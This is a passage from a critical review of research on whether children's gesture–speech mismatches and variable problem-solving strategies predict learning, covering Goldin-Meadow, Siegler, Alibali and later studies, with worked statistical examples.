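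Telling children to gesture seems to have led them to express the same sort of gesture-only strategies that discordant children show on their own, and then to learn better. But the comparison group had to keep their hands still, which might have handicapped them. In *Explaining Math*, Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum and colleagues found that both adults and children remembered more letters or words when they gestured while explaining math than when they did not. So gesturing may free up mental capacity as well as bring out ideas. This doesn't contradict the earlier word-recall experiment, because having two ideas could be tiring even if gesturing makes them easier to explain.

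Gesturing is not necessary for learning. Many of the children whom Alibali and Goldin-Meadow screened for their training study never gestured during the pretest or the lesson, and some of them still learned equivalence. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues suggested giving such children the word-recall task to find out which had two ideas active, then checking whether those children learned as much as children who produced mismatches.

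### Adding variability or adding a correct idea

When Broaders and colleagues told children to gesture, the children's strategies became more varied, and many of the new ones were correct. Having more strategies might have helped the children learn by making them more open to any new idea, or they might have benefited simply from gaining a correct strategy.

Goldin-Meadow, Cook and Mitchell (2009), in *Gesturing Gives Children New Ideas About Math*, came closer to separating the two explanations. They worked with 128 children aged nine and ten who had solved no pretest problems. For a problem such as 4 + 3 + 6 = _ + 6, some children learned to hold two fingers in a V under the 4 and the 3 and then point at the blank. The movement represents grouping the two numbers that add up to the answer. *Support of mathematical thinking through embodied cognition* notes that nobody told the children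 what it meant. Other children learned a partially correct version that grouped the wrong two numbers, and a third group made no gestures.

Goldin-Meadow, Cook and Mitchell found that children who made the correct gesture learned more than those who made the partially correct one, who in turn learned more than those who did not gesture. The content of the gesture therefore matters, because both gestures added a second strategy to whatever the child was saying and should have helped equally if only variability mattered. The advantage of the partially correct gesture over not gesturing is harder to interpret, because it still conveyed the useful idea of grouping two of the numbers. A gesture for a completely incorrect strategy, such as adding every number, would be a cleaner test of variability alone.

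The experimenters also found that the benefit depended on whether the children began to say what they had previously only gestured. This is expected under the 1993 model, in which learning ends with the child putting the gestured idea into words. It is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers assigned the gestures but not which children would put them into words. The children who did so may have been quicker learners anyway.

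Other experiments suggest that gestures can help even when they don't add a second strategy. Wakefield and James (2015) cite work in which children learned more from a lesson when they gestured than when they only spoke, whether or not the gestures matched their words. In one of those experiments, reported in *Gesturing makes learning last*, Cook, Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow (2007) found that children who had to gesture while learning a new mathematical concept retained it better. A gesture that repeats the spoken strategy doesn't add variability, so something else must explain its benefit.

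A second strategy can still add to that benefit. Kersey, Carrazza and colleagues (2024) summarise several experiments in *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math equivalence*, and report that children learn more when speech and gesture present different strategies than when speech presents both, or when speech and gesture present the same one. Both strategies in their own lesson were correct. Together with the 2009 result, this suggests that a second strategy helps mainly if it is a good one.

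### Gestures compared with moving objects

Kersey and colleagues also tested whether it matters how the hands convey a strategy. In their first experiment, 71 third- and fourth-graders who had failed every pretest problem learned to say, "I want to make one side equal to the other side." While saying it, half used the V gesture to group the two numbers. The others picked up magnetic tiles showing the two numbers and held them together over the blank. *From Action to Abstraction*, an earlier experiment, had found that both kinds of movement taught children to solve problems like those in the lesson, but only gestures helped them with new kinds of problem.

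Immediately after Kersey's lesson, children in the gesture group solved 53 per cent of the problems and those in the action group solved 47 per cent. Four weeks later the figures were 63 and 42 per cent. Only the gesture group improved significantly over those four weeks. Both groups had expressed the same two correct strategies, so neither the number of strategies nor their correctness explains the difference. Kersey and colleagues suggest that gestures are more abstract than actions, which makes the lesson a little harder at first but more useful later. The experiment had no speech-only group, so it can't show how much either movement added to the words.

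In a second experiment, another 71 children learned both movements, in one order or the other. In both experiments, the researchers also recorded which children had produced mismatches before the lesson. These children had larger repertoires, as the 1993 model would predict. In the first experiment they averaged 3.50 strategies, compared with 2.00 for children who gestured without mismatches. The two groups expressed almost the same number in speech, 1.55 and 1.57.

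But the mismatches did not predict learning. The overall difference between the two groups had a p-value of .84 in the first experiment and .79 in the second. Kersey and colleagues state that they did not replicate the earlier findings. Together, the two analyses covered about a hundred children, compared with 37 in the 1988 experiment.

One possible reason is that they counted a child as a mismatcher after a single mismatch in four explanations, a looser rule than the three out of six used in 1988. If coders wrongly recorded a mismatch in one out of ten matching explanations, a child who always matched would have a 34 per cent chance of being classed as a mismatcher.

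Kersey and colleagues emphasize the lesson more. It taught every child to say one correct strategy while showing another, so it may have given children without mismatches the second idea that mismatchers already had. In the second experiment, children without mismatches did better if they used the tiles before the gestures, while the order made no difference to mismatchers. The researchers take this as a sign that the children without mismatches were less ready to learn. However, the interaction between order and mismatching was only just significant (p = .039) and came from a secondary analysis.

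Their explanation fits the 1993 model, but they offered it after the prediction had failed. A study could test it by teaching half the children the same strategies in speech alone. If the explanation is right, mismatch should predict who learns from the speech-only lesson but not who learns from the lesson that also teaches the gestures.

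## Siegler's studies of addition and number conservation

Robert Siegler studied how a child's strategies vary from one problem to the next, whereas a gesture–speech mismatch occurs within a single explanation. He recorded which strategy a child used on each problem over days or weeks of practice. Unlike a single pretest, such a record can show what the child was doing just before a new strategy appeared.

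### How children discover counting on

When young children first learn to add 2 and 3, they typically count out two fingers, count out three more, and then count all five. Researchers call this the sum strategy. Older children often use the min strategy, in which they start from the larger number and count on ("3, 4, 5"). The name comes from the number of counts, which equals the smaller (minimum) of the two numbers. Schools teach the sum strategy, but children seem to invent the min strategy themselves.

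In a study published in 1989, Siegler and Eric Jenkins tried to record the moment when a child invents a new strategy. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) reports that Siegler and Jenkins interviewed eight children every week for 11 weeks, with about 15 addition problems each time. After each problem they asked how the child had got the answer, and they used videotapes to work out which strategy the child had used. Seven of the eight children began to use the min strategy, apparently during the recorded sessions and without any help from the experimenter.

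Siegler's *Transitions in Strategy Choices* described the study while it was still under way. The children were four or five years old, and a pretest had screened out any who showed signs of already knowing the min strategy. This earlier account reports nine children and short daily sessions, so it differs in some details from the later one. Some children realised that they had found a new and quicker way to add. Others said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number, so the researchers could not have dated the discoveries from the children's reports alone.

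Children took longer than usual on the problem where they discovered the min strategy, and also on the problems immediately before it. They do not seem to have been stuck, since they were making few errors and some had already solved exactly the same problem in an earlier session. Most of the discoveries came on ordinary problems such as 2 + 5 and 4 + 1.

Siegler and Jenkins also included problems such as 23 + 1, which are tedious to solve by counting everything. In the earlier account, Siegler thought these problems strongly promoted discovery, because use of the min strategy rose from 15 to 65 per cent of counting trials within two sessions. In their final analysis, they concluded more cautiously that the problems led children who already had the min strategy to use it more, but did not lead the others to invent it. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, since one of the discoveries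 did happen on 1 + 24.

The slower answers are interesting because they came before a discovery that the children's accuracy didn't predict. But Siegler and Jenkins found them by looking back from each discovery, which doesn't show how often a child slowed down and then discovered nothing. Answering more slowly is also different from using more varied strategies.

Some evidence suggests that the children's repertoires had grown too. Before discovering the min strategy, children generally invented a shortcut version of the sum strategy, in which they counted "1, 2" on one hand and continued with "3, 4, 5" on the other. However, all eight children invented the shortcut, including the one who never discovered the min strategy, so an observer could not have used it to predict which child would fail to discover that strategy.

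Jones and VanLehn note that children mix their strategies throughout, sometimes changing from one problem to the next. The addition study clearly supports the claim that variability is high during change, but it provides much less evidence about whether variability rises beforehand. Because only one child failed to discover the strategy, the study can't show whether variability predicts who will learn.

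The sum and min strategies also both give the right answer. Siegler and Jenkins suggested that children may often replace a wrong strategy with a right one because they get stuck, while a change that only saves effort usually has other causes. If so, the signs that precede the min strategy may differ from those that precede an understanding of conservation.

### Training five-year-olds in number conservation

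In *How does change occur* (1995), Siegler turned to number conservation, a task on which children start with wrong answers. An adult lines up two equal rows of objects, spreads one out, and asks whether the rows still have the same number. Young children often say the longer row has more.

Siegler gave four training sessions to five-year-olds who had not mastered the task. One group only heard whether each answer was right. A second group also explained their own reasoning. Children in the third group heard the right answer and then had to explain how the experimenter had known it. The third group learned the most. Children whose reasoning varied more on the pretest also tended to learn more from the training.

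Siegler could decide which lesson each child received but not how varied each child's reasoning was, so children whose reasoning was more varied may also have differed in other ways that helped them learn.

The most obvious such difference is how much the children already knew. For example, two children might each attempt 12 pretest problems. One always judges by the length of the row. The other judges by length on eight problems, but on the other four correctly says that nobody added or took anything away. The second child has an entropy of 0.92 bits and the first has zero, but the second child also solved four more problems. If the second child goes on to learn more, either difference could be the reason.

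Siegler's result supports the claim that variability predicts who will learn, since the pretest came before the training. But some children who have "not mastered" a task can already be partly right, whereas every child in the 1988 equivalence experiment had failed the whole pretest. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that variability predicts learning better than current performance does.

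Siegler thought this finding held more widely. According to Bower's 2001 *Science News* report, *Learning in Waves*, he saw four consistent findings in roughly 50 microgenetic studies from the previous decade. One was that children who come up with several strategies, even wrong ones, frequently learn more than children with only one or two, even right ones.

But the number of strategies children use can't do much to predict which of them will learn if almost all of them use about the same number. Bower also describes a study in which Siegler and Zhe Chen watched toddlers try to reach a toy with one of six tools. Nearly all used three or four strategies, such as leaning forward, asking their mother for help or trying the wrong tool.

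### Does variability rise before the change?

Siegler and Svetina (2002), in *A microgenetic/cross-sectional study of matrix completion*, come closer to settling the order of events. They studied 135 Slovenian children solving matrix problems. Chen, Honomichl and colleagues describe the task in *Aiming to Complete the Matrix*. A child sees a grid of objects that vary in one way along the rows, such as size, and in another way down the columns, such as shade. One corner is empty, and the child has to choose the object that fits both patterns. Before children can do this, they often choose a copy of an object already in the grid.

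Siegler and Svetina followed six-year-olds over seven sessions and compared the changes they saw with the differences between six- and seven-year-olds. The two patterns were very similar, which makes it less likely that repeated testing had produced an artificial kind of learning. Children's errors became increasingly variable shortly before the children discovered the correct strategy. Once they had used it, it quickly became their main strategy.

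Siegler and Svetina's result is better evidence than the addition study that variability rises before change, because they looked at variation among errors, which doesn't rise automatically when a child starts to succeed. A child who goes from making one kind of mistake to making three has changed in some way, even if the score is still zero.

Guessing may explain some of the varied errors before a discovery, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Chen and colleagues gave children six options for each matrix, so a child who abandoned a faulty rule and picked at random would make five errors on average, of several kinds, before choosing correctly. If researchers treated the first correct choice as the discovery, they would see varied errors followed by a "discovery" in a child who had learned nothing. But such a child would soon go back to making mistakes, whereas Siegler and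 Svetina's children quickly came to rely on the correct strategy. Some children may still have guessed for a while before they understood.

The rise in variability also doesn't establish that the more variable children learned more. IQ was correlated with how much a child learned, so anyone who wants to use error variability to choose which children to teach would have to show that it improves predictions made from an ordinary ability test.

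### How strategies compete

Siegler argues that children mix strategies because the strategies compete. He and his colleagues built this idea into a computer simulation of children's arithmetic. Each time the simulated child uses a strategy, the program records its speed and accuracy. It uses these records to calculate the strategy's strength, which depends on how well the strategy has worked both in general and on the particular problem. The chance of choosing a strategy is its strength divided by the total strength of all the strategies.

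The problem matters because a strategy can be better for some sums than for others. Counting from one takes ten counts for both 9 + 1 and 5 + 5, while the min strategy takes one count for 9 + 1 and five for 5 + 5. Young children also find each count slower and harder when they start from a number other than one. The simulated child therefore learns to use the min strategy on 9 + 1 but keeps counting from one on 5 + 5, as real children tend to do.

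A new strategy has no record of success, so under this rule the child would almost never try it. Siegler therefore gave new strategies extra strength, which he called novelty points. These fade as the child gains experience with the strategy. If it works well, its record of success makes up for the lost points, and the child uses the older strategies on a smaller share of problems.

Here is an invented example in number conservation. Each strength stands for a strategy's overall record. The child starts with two wrong strategies, saying that the longer row has more and saying that the more tightly packed row has more. In session 3, the child begins to reason that the number is the same because nobody added or removed anything. The last two columns show how often the child should be right and the entropy of the child's choices.

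| Session | Strength of "longer row" | Strength of "tighter row" | Strength of "nothing added" | Expected correct | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 90% | 0.57 |

In session 3, for example, the total strength is 5, so the shares are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The entropy is 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.46, or 1.52 bits.

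Entropy doubles between sessions 1 and 2, while the child is still getting every problem wrong and has no new strategy. The child's favourite strategy has lost strength because it kept failing, so the child uses the other wrong strategy on a larger share of the problems, even though that strategy's own strength hasn't changed. This first rise in entropy would be an early warning signal. Entropy rises again in session 3, but the first correct answers appear in the same session, so by then an observer could see the change from the score alone.

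The early rise in entropy depends on the old strategy weakening before the new one appears. If the child had kept the strengths of 18 and 2 until the correct strategy appeared with a strength of 5, entropy would have jumped from 0.47 to 1.10 bits in the session of the discovery, with no earlier rise.

This may help reconcile the addition and matrix studies. A child who always chooses a copy of an object in the grid keeps getting matrix problems wrong, which should weaken that strategy and allow other mistakes to appear. A child who counts everything from one keeps getting the right answer, so little would weaken that strategy before the child discovers the min strategy. The same reasoning could explain why the correct matrix strategy quickly replaced the others, since they all produced wrong answers. These are inferences from the model, and none of the three studies measured the strategies'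 strengths directly.

Competition also doesn't explain where a new strategy comes from. In the table, "nothing added" simply appears in session 3. Siegler called this perhaps the most conspicuous gap in the simulation, and he started the study with Jenkins because of it.

Later programs tried to fill this gap. Jones and VanLehn wrote one that begins with the sum strategy and counts on simulated fingers. After many problems, it detects that the number of raised fingers always matches the count. It then uses the fingers to determine when to stop, so it no longer has to restart the count for the second hand. This is the shortcut strategy that all eight children invented, and the program reaches it through successful practice, without ever getting stuck. To get the program to take the next step, starting with the larger number, Jones and VanLehn had to make it fail some of the time when it counted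 the larger number second, on the assumption that children would find this confusing.

*SCADS*, a simulation by Jeff Shrager and Siegler, combines strategy choice with strategy discovery. It discovers the same addition strategies as children, in the same order, without failing first. These programs show that discovery without failure is possible, but not that children's minds work the same way. If children do make some discoveries like this, a teacher who waits for them to struggle would not see those discoveries coming.

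### What averages hide

For about 15 years, many researchers believed that first and second graders always add by counting on from the larger number, which is called the min strategy. They believed this because average solution times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as the strategy predicts. In a 1987 study (*The perils of averaging data over strategies*), Siegler found the same straight line when he averaged all the trials. But he had also asked the children how they solved each problem, and they reported using the min strategy on only 36 per cent of trials. Most children reported at least three strategies.

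The solution times suggest that the children's reports were largely accurate. The min model accounted for 86 per cent of the variance in times when children said they had used the min strategy, but never as much as 40 per cent when they reported any other strategy. Averaging the times had made it look as if children who used several strategies used only one.

Averaging over children causes a different problem, because it can make sudden changes look gradual. In the addition study, some children discovered the min strategy within the first five sessions and others between the 25th and the 30th. Suppose six children discovered it in sessions 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 and 28, and each never used it before then and always used it afterwards. Each child's use would jump from zero to 100 per cent at once, but the group's average would take 25 sessions to rise that far, in steps of about 17 percentage points.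 With a few hundred children, the steps would be too small to see, and the average would look like slow, steady learning.

The average in any session is the share of children who have already switched, so it reflects when the children changed but not how suddenly each one did. Six children who all increased their use of the strategy slowly could produce almost the same curve.

Averaging can hide a short burst of variability in the same way. Suppose each of the six children has an entropy of 1.5 bits in the session before switching and zero in every other session. Because no two children have their burst on the same day, the group's average entropy never rises above 0.25 bits. A researcher who saw only the average could easily miss the bursts.

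Siegler told Bower that individual children usually learn gradually and often go back to older strategies after finding better ones. He calls this pattern overlapping waves, because several strategies rise and fall at once. In his view, the traditional picture of development as a staircase is an illusion. In that picture, every child of a given age thinks the same way and then steps up to the next level.

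Researchers can avoid the averaging problem by aligning the children's records on the session in which each child made the discovery and averaging the sessions before it. The six bursts would then form one clear peak. But this analysis excludes children who never make the discovery, and they are needed to measure how often variability rises without a discovery following. Researchers could include them by pairing each one with a child who did make the discovery, using that child's discovery date for both, and checking whether variability rose before that date in both children.

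## Later tests of whether variability predicts learning

*How Children Change Their Minds* (Alibali, 1999) found no link between variability and learning in a sample nearly four times the size of the 1988 equivalence experiment's. The 143 third- and fourth-graders had each failed six equations at the blackboard. Alibali randomly assigned each child to one of five treatments, in which they tried three more equations.

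A control group got no feedback on their answers, and a feedback group was told only whether they were right. The other three groups got the same feedback and a very short lesson. Children in the principle group were told to make both sides of the problem equal. Those in the analogy group were told that the equation is like a seesaw that has to balance. Those in the procedure group were told that one number appears on both sides, so they only needed to add the others.

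Before the treatment, Alibali counted how many strategies each child expressed in speech or gesture across the six explanations, and how many of the explanations were mismatches. The children averaged about two and a half strategies and nearly two mismatches. The two counts were closely correlated, at 0.75, but neither predicted which children would later solve problems like those in the lesson or problems of a new kind.

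Alibali had expected the opposite because of the 1988 result. An unfamiliar method can't explain the failure, since she used the same coding of speech and gesture as the earlier equivalence studies and had helped develop the 1993 model.

### Did too few children learn?

Alibali suggests that so few children learned in most of the groups that a real relationship could have been hidden. This explanation fits the control and feedback groups, where almost nobody improved, but it is less convincing for the others. On the written test, 36 per cent of the analogy group improved, which is about the success rate in the 1988 experiment. The procedure group had the opposite problem, because 91 per cent improved. Only three of those 32 children did not, so there were hardly any non-learners to compare with the learners.

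The table gives the number of children who improved on three of Alibali's measures, calculated from her published odds ratios. The second column is for equations with the blank at the end instead of just after the equal sign, and the third is for equations in which no number appeared on both sides.

| Treatment | Like the lesson (written) | Blank moved (blackboard) | No repeated number (written) |
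|---|---|---|---|
| Control (26 children) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback (29) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Principle (28) | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Analogy (28) | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Procedure (32) | 27 | 10 | 1 |

A group can't show whether a sign predicts success if all of its children succeed or none do. The number of children multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share who succeeded, gives a rough measure of how much a group can show. For the 1988 experiment, in which 14 of 37 children succeeded, this is 8.7. Added up over Alibali's five groups, it is 14.6 for the first column, 15.3 for the second and 11.5 for the third. By this measure, her study was at least as sensitive as the 1988 experiment, whose result it failed to reproduce.

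Leaving out the whole procedure group still gives 10.4, 8.4 and 10.5, so the remaining children could show about as much as those in 1988. This matters because someone defending the 1988 result could object that mismatch was never supposed to predict learning from a procedure. Five children in the procedure group do seem to have learned the wrong rule, adding the first two numbers, which gives the right answer when the blank comes directly after the equal sign but the wrong one when it comes at the end.

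Two other features of the study could have hidden an effect. The procedure group started with the least variability, averaging one mismatch per child compared with about two in the other groups, so it contained few of the children expected to be readiest to learn. The principle lesson was also much less effective than similar lessons in earlier research. Alibali thinks this may be because her instructor didn't gesture while explaining phrases such as "before the equal sign". Even children who were ready to learn might have been unable to follow the lesson.

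Her result is therefore good evidence against a relationship as strong as the 1988 data suggested, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, which neither study had enough children to detect reliably.

### Strategies that a short test misses

A child can have a strategy without using it in any of six explanations. Alibali calculated how likely this was, assuming that children used all their strategies equally often and that each strategy had 12 chances to appear, six in speech and six in gesture. The probability of missing a particular strategy was 0.0002 (0.5^12) for a child with two strategies and 0.03 for a child with four. She concluded that missed strategies were rare.

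The conclusion depends on children using each strategy equally often. If a child uses a strategy only a tenth of the time, the probability of missing it is 0.9^12, or about 0.28.

Twelve chances is also too many. The children gestured in only about 62 per cent of their explanations, so the average child gave six spoken explanations and about four gestured ones. Speech and gesture also tend to express the same strategy. If they always did, the six explanations would provide only six separate chances. A strategy that a child could express only in gesture would have about four chances to appear.

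| Share of the time the child uses the strategy | Missed in 12 chances | Missed in 6 | Missed in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| A quarter | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| A tenth | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Suppose a child adds all the numbers on 80 per cent of problems and uses each of two other strategies on 10 per cent, and the child's gestures always match their speech. On a six-problem pretest, this child would show one strategy 26 per cent of the time, two strategies 54 per cent of the time and all three 20 per cent of the time. Researchers could therefore class the same child as consistent on one pretest and variable on another, even if the child had not changed.

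Errors like these make any real link between variability and learning look weaker. The correlation of 0.75 between Alibali's counts of strategies and mismatches does not show that either count was reliable, because both came from the same six explanations. If a gesture-only strategy did not appear in those explanations, both counts would be too low.

This could help explain why Alibali found no relationship. But the 1988 experiment also used six explanations, and it did find a relationship. If short tests usually hide most of a relationship, a strong result from a small study with a short test either reflects a very strong relationship or is partly due to luck.

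### Which children dropped strategies

In Alibali's study, children who started with more strategies were more likely to have dropped at least one by the posttest. This fits the idea that children first add strategies and then discard them. However, children who started with few strategies were no more likely than the others to add new ones, which does not fit that idea.

Children who use more strategies are more likely to drop one partly because they have more to drop. Suppose every strategy has a 40 per cent chance of disappearing, whichever child uses it. A child with one strategy then has a 40 per cent chance of losing it, while the chance of losing at least one is 64 per cent for a child with two and 87 per cent for a child with four. Alibali considered whether extreme scores were simply regressing to the mean, and rejected this because children with few strategies didn't gain more than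 other children. That argument doesn't address the difference in how many strategies children have to lose, which would matter even if no child gained a strategy.

The same problem affects her finding about sudden change. Of the 117 children whose strategies changed, 24 per cent replaced all their pretest strategies with new ones. Children with few mismatches were the most likely to do this. But if each strategy has a 40 per cent chance of disappearing, a child with four strategies will lose them all less than 3 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a child with one. To show that variability itself affects how children change, researchers would have to compare how often individual strategies disappear in variable and consistent children.

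Even so, the sudden changes matter when using variability to predict change. Among children who had no mismatches on the pretest and later adopted a new strategy, 44 per cent dropped all their other strategies. They went from one settled approach to another without mixing strategies on either test, although they may have done so briefly during the lesson.

Strategies that children expressed only in gesture were especially short-lived. On the pretest, 38 children gestured a correct strategy that they never put into words, and 76 per cent of them dropped at least one such strategy by the posttest, while 40 per cent of all the children dropped an incorrect strategy that they had spoken. The whole session lasted about 40 minutes. Some of the gestured strategies probably persisted but were missed, since each had only four chances to appear. Either way, a teacher who sees a child gesture a correct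 idea can't count on seeing it again half an hour later.

Missed strategies could also explain an odd result in the control group. Without any feedback or teaching, 35 per cent of these children produced a new strategy on the posttest, always in gesture alone. They may have been trying out new ideas or, as Alibali acknowledges, they may have had those ideas all along and not shown them the first time.

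### Number words

Young children learn the meanings of number words slowly and in order. A child who can count to ten may still hand over a random number of toy fish when asked for three. In *Number gestures predict learning of number words*, Gibson, Gunderson and colleagues (2019) studied 47 children, aged three to five, who understood only "one", or only "one" and "two".

The researchers showed the children cards with different numbers of objects and asked how many there were. Some children said "three" while holding up two fingers, which is a mismatch. The researchers classed a child as a mismatcher if the child made at least one mismatch on either of the next two numbers they had yet to learn, and 23 of the 47 children did.

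Each child then had four training sessions of one of two kinds, chosen at random. In one kind, the child counted small sets of dots and beads with the experimenter. In the other, the experimenter also named the total and compared the set with one that had a different number of beads. Over about three weeks, 16 of the 47 children learned the meaning of at least one new number word.

Among children given the richer training, mismatchers had about 14 times the odds of learning a new number as the other children. Among those given the counting training, mismatchers had about half the odds of the others, a difference that could easily have been chance. The estimate of 14 is very imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.5 to 134) because only 22 children received the richer training. The evidence that mismatch mattered more with one kind of training than the other was also borderline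 (p = .0495).

This study has an advantage over the earlier arguments about which lessons suit children who are ready. The researchers assigned the two kinds of training at random and set out to test whether their effects depended on mismatch, rather than proposing this afterward to explain a disappointing result. They also accounted for how many number words each child already understood and how high the child could count. Children who could count higher were more likely to learn, but this didn't explain the mismatchers' advantage.

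A 2004 study of balance problems by Karen Pine, Nicola Lufkin and David Messer similarly found that mismatch predicted learning only after rich instruction. Kersey and colleagues also gave a rich lesson, but mismatch didn't predict who learned from it. They suggested that the lesson had given the other children the second idea that mismatchers already had. So rich instruction has been used to explain both why mismatch predicted learning and why it didn't. These explanations don't help teachers much until someone can say beforehand which lessons will have which effect.

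### Deaf children and adults

Studies of deaf children who sign can test whether a mismatch requires two channels. Hearing children might produce mismatches because they can express one idea in speech and another with their hands, whereas signing children use their hands for both language and gesture. According to VL2's *The Importance of Gesture in Child Development*, a research brief from Gallaudet University, researchers had wondered whether mismatches could appear in the hands alone.

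Goldin-Meadow, Shield and colleagues (2012), in *The gestures ASL signers use tell us when they are ready*, asked 40 deaf children aged nine to 12, all users of American Sign Language, to explain their answers to equivalence problems, and then gave them a lesson. Those whose gestures often conveyed different information from their signs were more likely to succeed after the lesson.

This makes it unlikely that mismatch depends on a division between mouth and hands. It also usefully repeats the 1988 result with the same concept and a different group of children. Michelle Perry and Anastasia Elder had extended the research to adults in a 1997 study of people working out how gears turn.

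But the positive results have mostly come from small groups, such as the 40 signers and the 22 children who received the richer number training. The two clearest failures, Alibali's study and the experiments by Kersey's group, were larger. In a small study, a relationship has to look strong to be statistically significant. If researchers are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, the published small studies will make the relationship look stronger than it is.

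After some lessons, children who produce gesture–speech mismatches on a mathematics problem have been more likely to learn than other children, but researchers can't yet say reliably which lessons those are. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the statement in Seccia and Goldin-Meadow's 2024 review that these children "are ready to learn that problem".

### Variety or the right idea

A child with several strategies is more likely to have a good one, which could be the real reason such children sometimes learn more.

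In the number-word study, for example, 20 of the 23 mismatchers had at least one mismatch in which their fingers showed the right number and their spoken word was wrong. Besides being inconsistent, these children could already show with their hands how many objects there were when they couldn't yet say it. Scoring only the accuracy of the fingers might have predicted learning just as well. Mismatch would then be a sign of what the children already knew, which their spoken answers had underestimated.

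Research on rulers instead sorts children by which wrong strategy they use. A crayon that starts at the 2 on a ruler and ends at the 5 is three units long. Many children say five, because they read the number at the end. Others say four, because they count the marks at 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead of the spaces between them. Both mistakes give the right answer when the crayon starts at zero, so children who make them can appear to understand rulers.

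Kwon, Congdon and colleagues (2024), in *Overturning Children's Misconceptions about Ruler Measurement*, gave second-graders eight problems in which they measured a crayon that didn't start at the ruler's zero. They classified each child by the strategy that matched at least five of the eight answers. In the first experiment, they could classify 39 of the 40 children. Of these, 11 already used the correct strategy, 19 counted marks, and 9 read off the number at the crayon's end.

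The researchers then compared several kinds of training across three experiments. In the most successful kinds, children measured a stick that didn't start at the ruler's zero mark and found out that their answer was wrong, for example by laying transparent chips over the ruler's units. Children improved significantly only when the training gave them such contrary evidence.

So children who rely mainly on one wrong strategy can learn if the lesson shows them that it fails, and they don't seem to need varied strategies first. But using the same strategy on five of eight problems is too loose a criterion to show that the children were consistent. A child who counted marks on five problems and read off the end number on three would be classed as a mark counter, with an entropy of 0.95 bits, close to the maximum for two strategies. Kwon and colleagues were testing lessons, and they didn't compare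 children with varied strategies to children without them.

A direct test would give the same lesson to three groups of children who all fail the pretest. The first group would use a single wrong strategy, the second would use two wrong strategies, and the third would use a wrong strategy and a correct one that they express only in gesture. If variability helps, both groups with two strategies should learn more than the group with one. If having a correct strategy matters instead, only the third group should have an advantage.

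The direct test would also need to check that the correct gestures last. In Alibali's study, most of the children who gestured a correct strategy had stopped doing so by the posttest, and her counts of strategies and mismatches did not distinguish correct ideas from incorrect ones. Her null result is therefore stronger evidence against the value of variety than against the value of a correct idea.

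### How quickly children change strategy

Newer research measures how long a child sticks with one approach before trying another. In *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children’s problem-solving*, Mistry, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of how second- and third-graders do sums such as 8 + 5. The model assumes that a child first tries to remember the answer. If nothing has come to mind by a certain moment, which the researchers call the switching time, the child may keep trying to remember, start counting, or split the sum into easier parts, such as 8 + 2 + 3. The model estimates the switching time from the speed and accuracy of the child's answers.

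Switching time is different from strategy variability. On every hard problem, one child might try to remember the answer for two seconds and then count. Another might try for six seconds, then count on some problems and split the numbers on others. The second child switches more slowly but is harder to predict. The model measures this unpredictability separately, as entropy.

Among the 105 children, those who switched sooner tended to score higher on standardised tests of arithmetic and mathematical reasoning. The correlations between these scores and switching time and two related measures were between 0.28 and 0.41 in size. Average entropy, the model's closest equivalent to strategy variability, was not one of these three measures.

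Most of these results compare children's strategies with their present mathematics scores, so they don't show who is about to improve. Mistry and colleagues also report that the model's measures together predicted later gains in arithmetic and reasoning, but they analysed changes over time in only 30 children, retested one to two years later. By then, the children were switching strategies sooner and remembering answers more efficiently, but their mix of strategies hadn't changed significantly.

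Switching time also barely differed between testing sessions, so children who switched quickly in one session did so in the next. This makes it a reliable measure of differences between children, but it also looks more like a lasting trait than a sign of a transitional state, which should come and go as the child learns.

Separating lasting differences from temporary ones takes many more observations of each child than six explanations in one sitting. *Protocol and preregistration for the CODEC project* (Coolen, van Langen and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to follow 600 children aged seven to ten for three years, testing them up to three times a day for one week each year. Earlier research suggests that children who vary a lot from one problem to the next are not necessarily those who vary most from day to day, so the researchers will measure the two kinds of variability separately.

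They propose that trying out strategies might lower a child's scores for a while but lead to faster progress later. They recognise that varied performance could instead mean the child isn't paying attention. To tell these apart, they plan to scan the brains of some of the children during reasoning problems. If the children are changing strategy, different problems should involve clearly different networks in the brain. If their attention is wandering, the same networks should be active to varying degrees.

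## Gear puzzles and blackboard proofs

Six explanations in one sitting give only a rough picture of how much a child's thinking varies. Researchers have collected much denser records from adults, tracking their eyes as they solve gear puzzles or filming them as they prove theorems at a blackboard. They looked for variability partly because, in physics and ecology, a system often fluctuates more before it leaves a stable state.

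### Why an unstable system fluctuates

If a marble sits in a bowl on a table that shakes slightly all the time, it stays close to the bottom when the bowl is steep. In a shallow bowl, the same shaking sends it further away and it takes longer to roll back.

Let x be the marble's position relative to the bottom. Over a short time dt, the slope pulls the marble back by kx·dt, where k is the strength of the pull. The shaking adds a random push that averages zero and has a variance of σ²·dt. The pull reduces the average of x² by a fraction 2k·dt, and the pushes increase it by σ²·dt. The two effects balance when the average of x² is σ²/(2k), which is the variance of x because x averages zero.

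The pushes average to zero, so a marble now at x will, on average, be at x·e^(−k) one time unit later. The correlation between the marble's positions one time unit apart is therefore e^(−k).

| | Pull (k) | Noise (σ²) | Variance | Correlation one unit later | Time to roll halfway back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep bowl | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| Shallow bowl | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 | 6.9 |
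| Steep bowl, harder shaking | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.7 |

When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the marble recovers ten times more slowly, which is called critical slowing down. If the bowl keeps flattening until it disappears, the marble rolls somewhere new, but the rising variance and slower recovery provide some warning beforehand.

A rise in variance alone doesn't show that a system is losing stability. In the last row, harder shaking produces the same tenfold rise even though the bowl is just as steep, but the correlation doesn't change.

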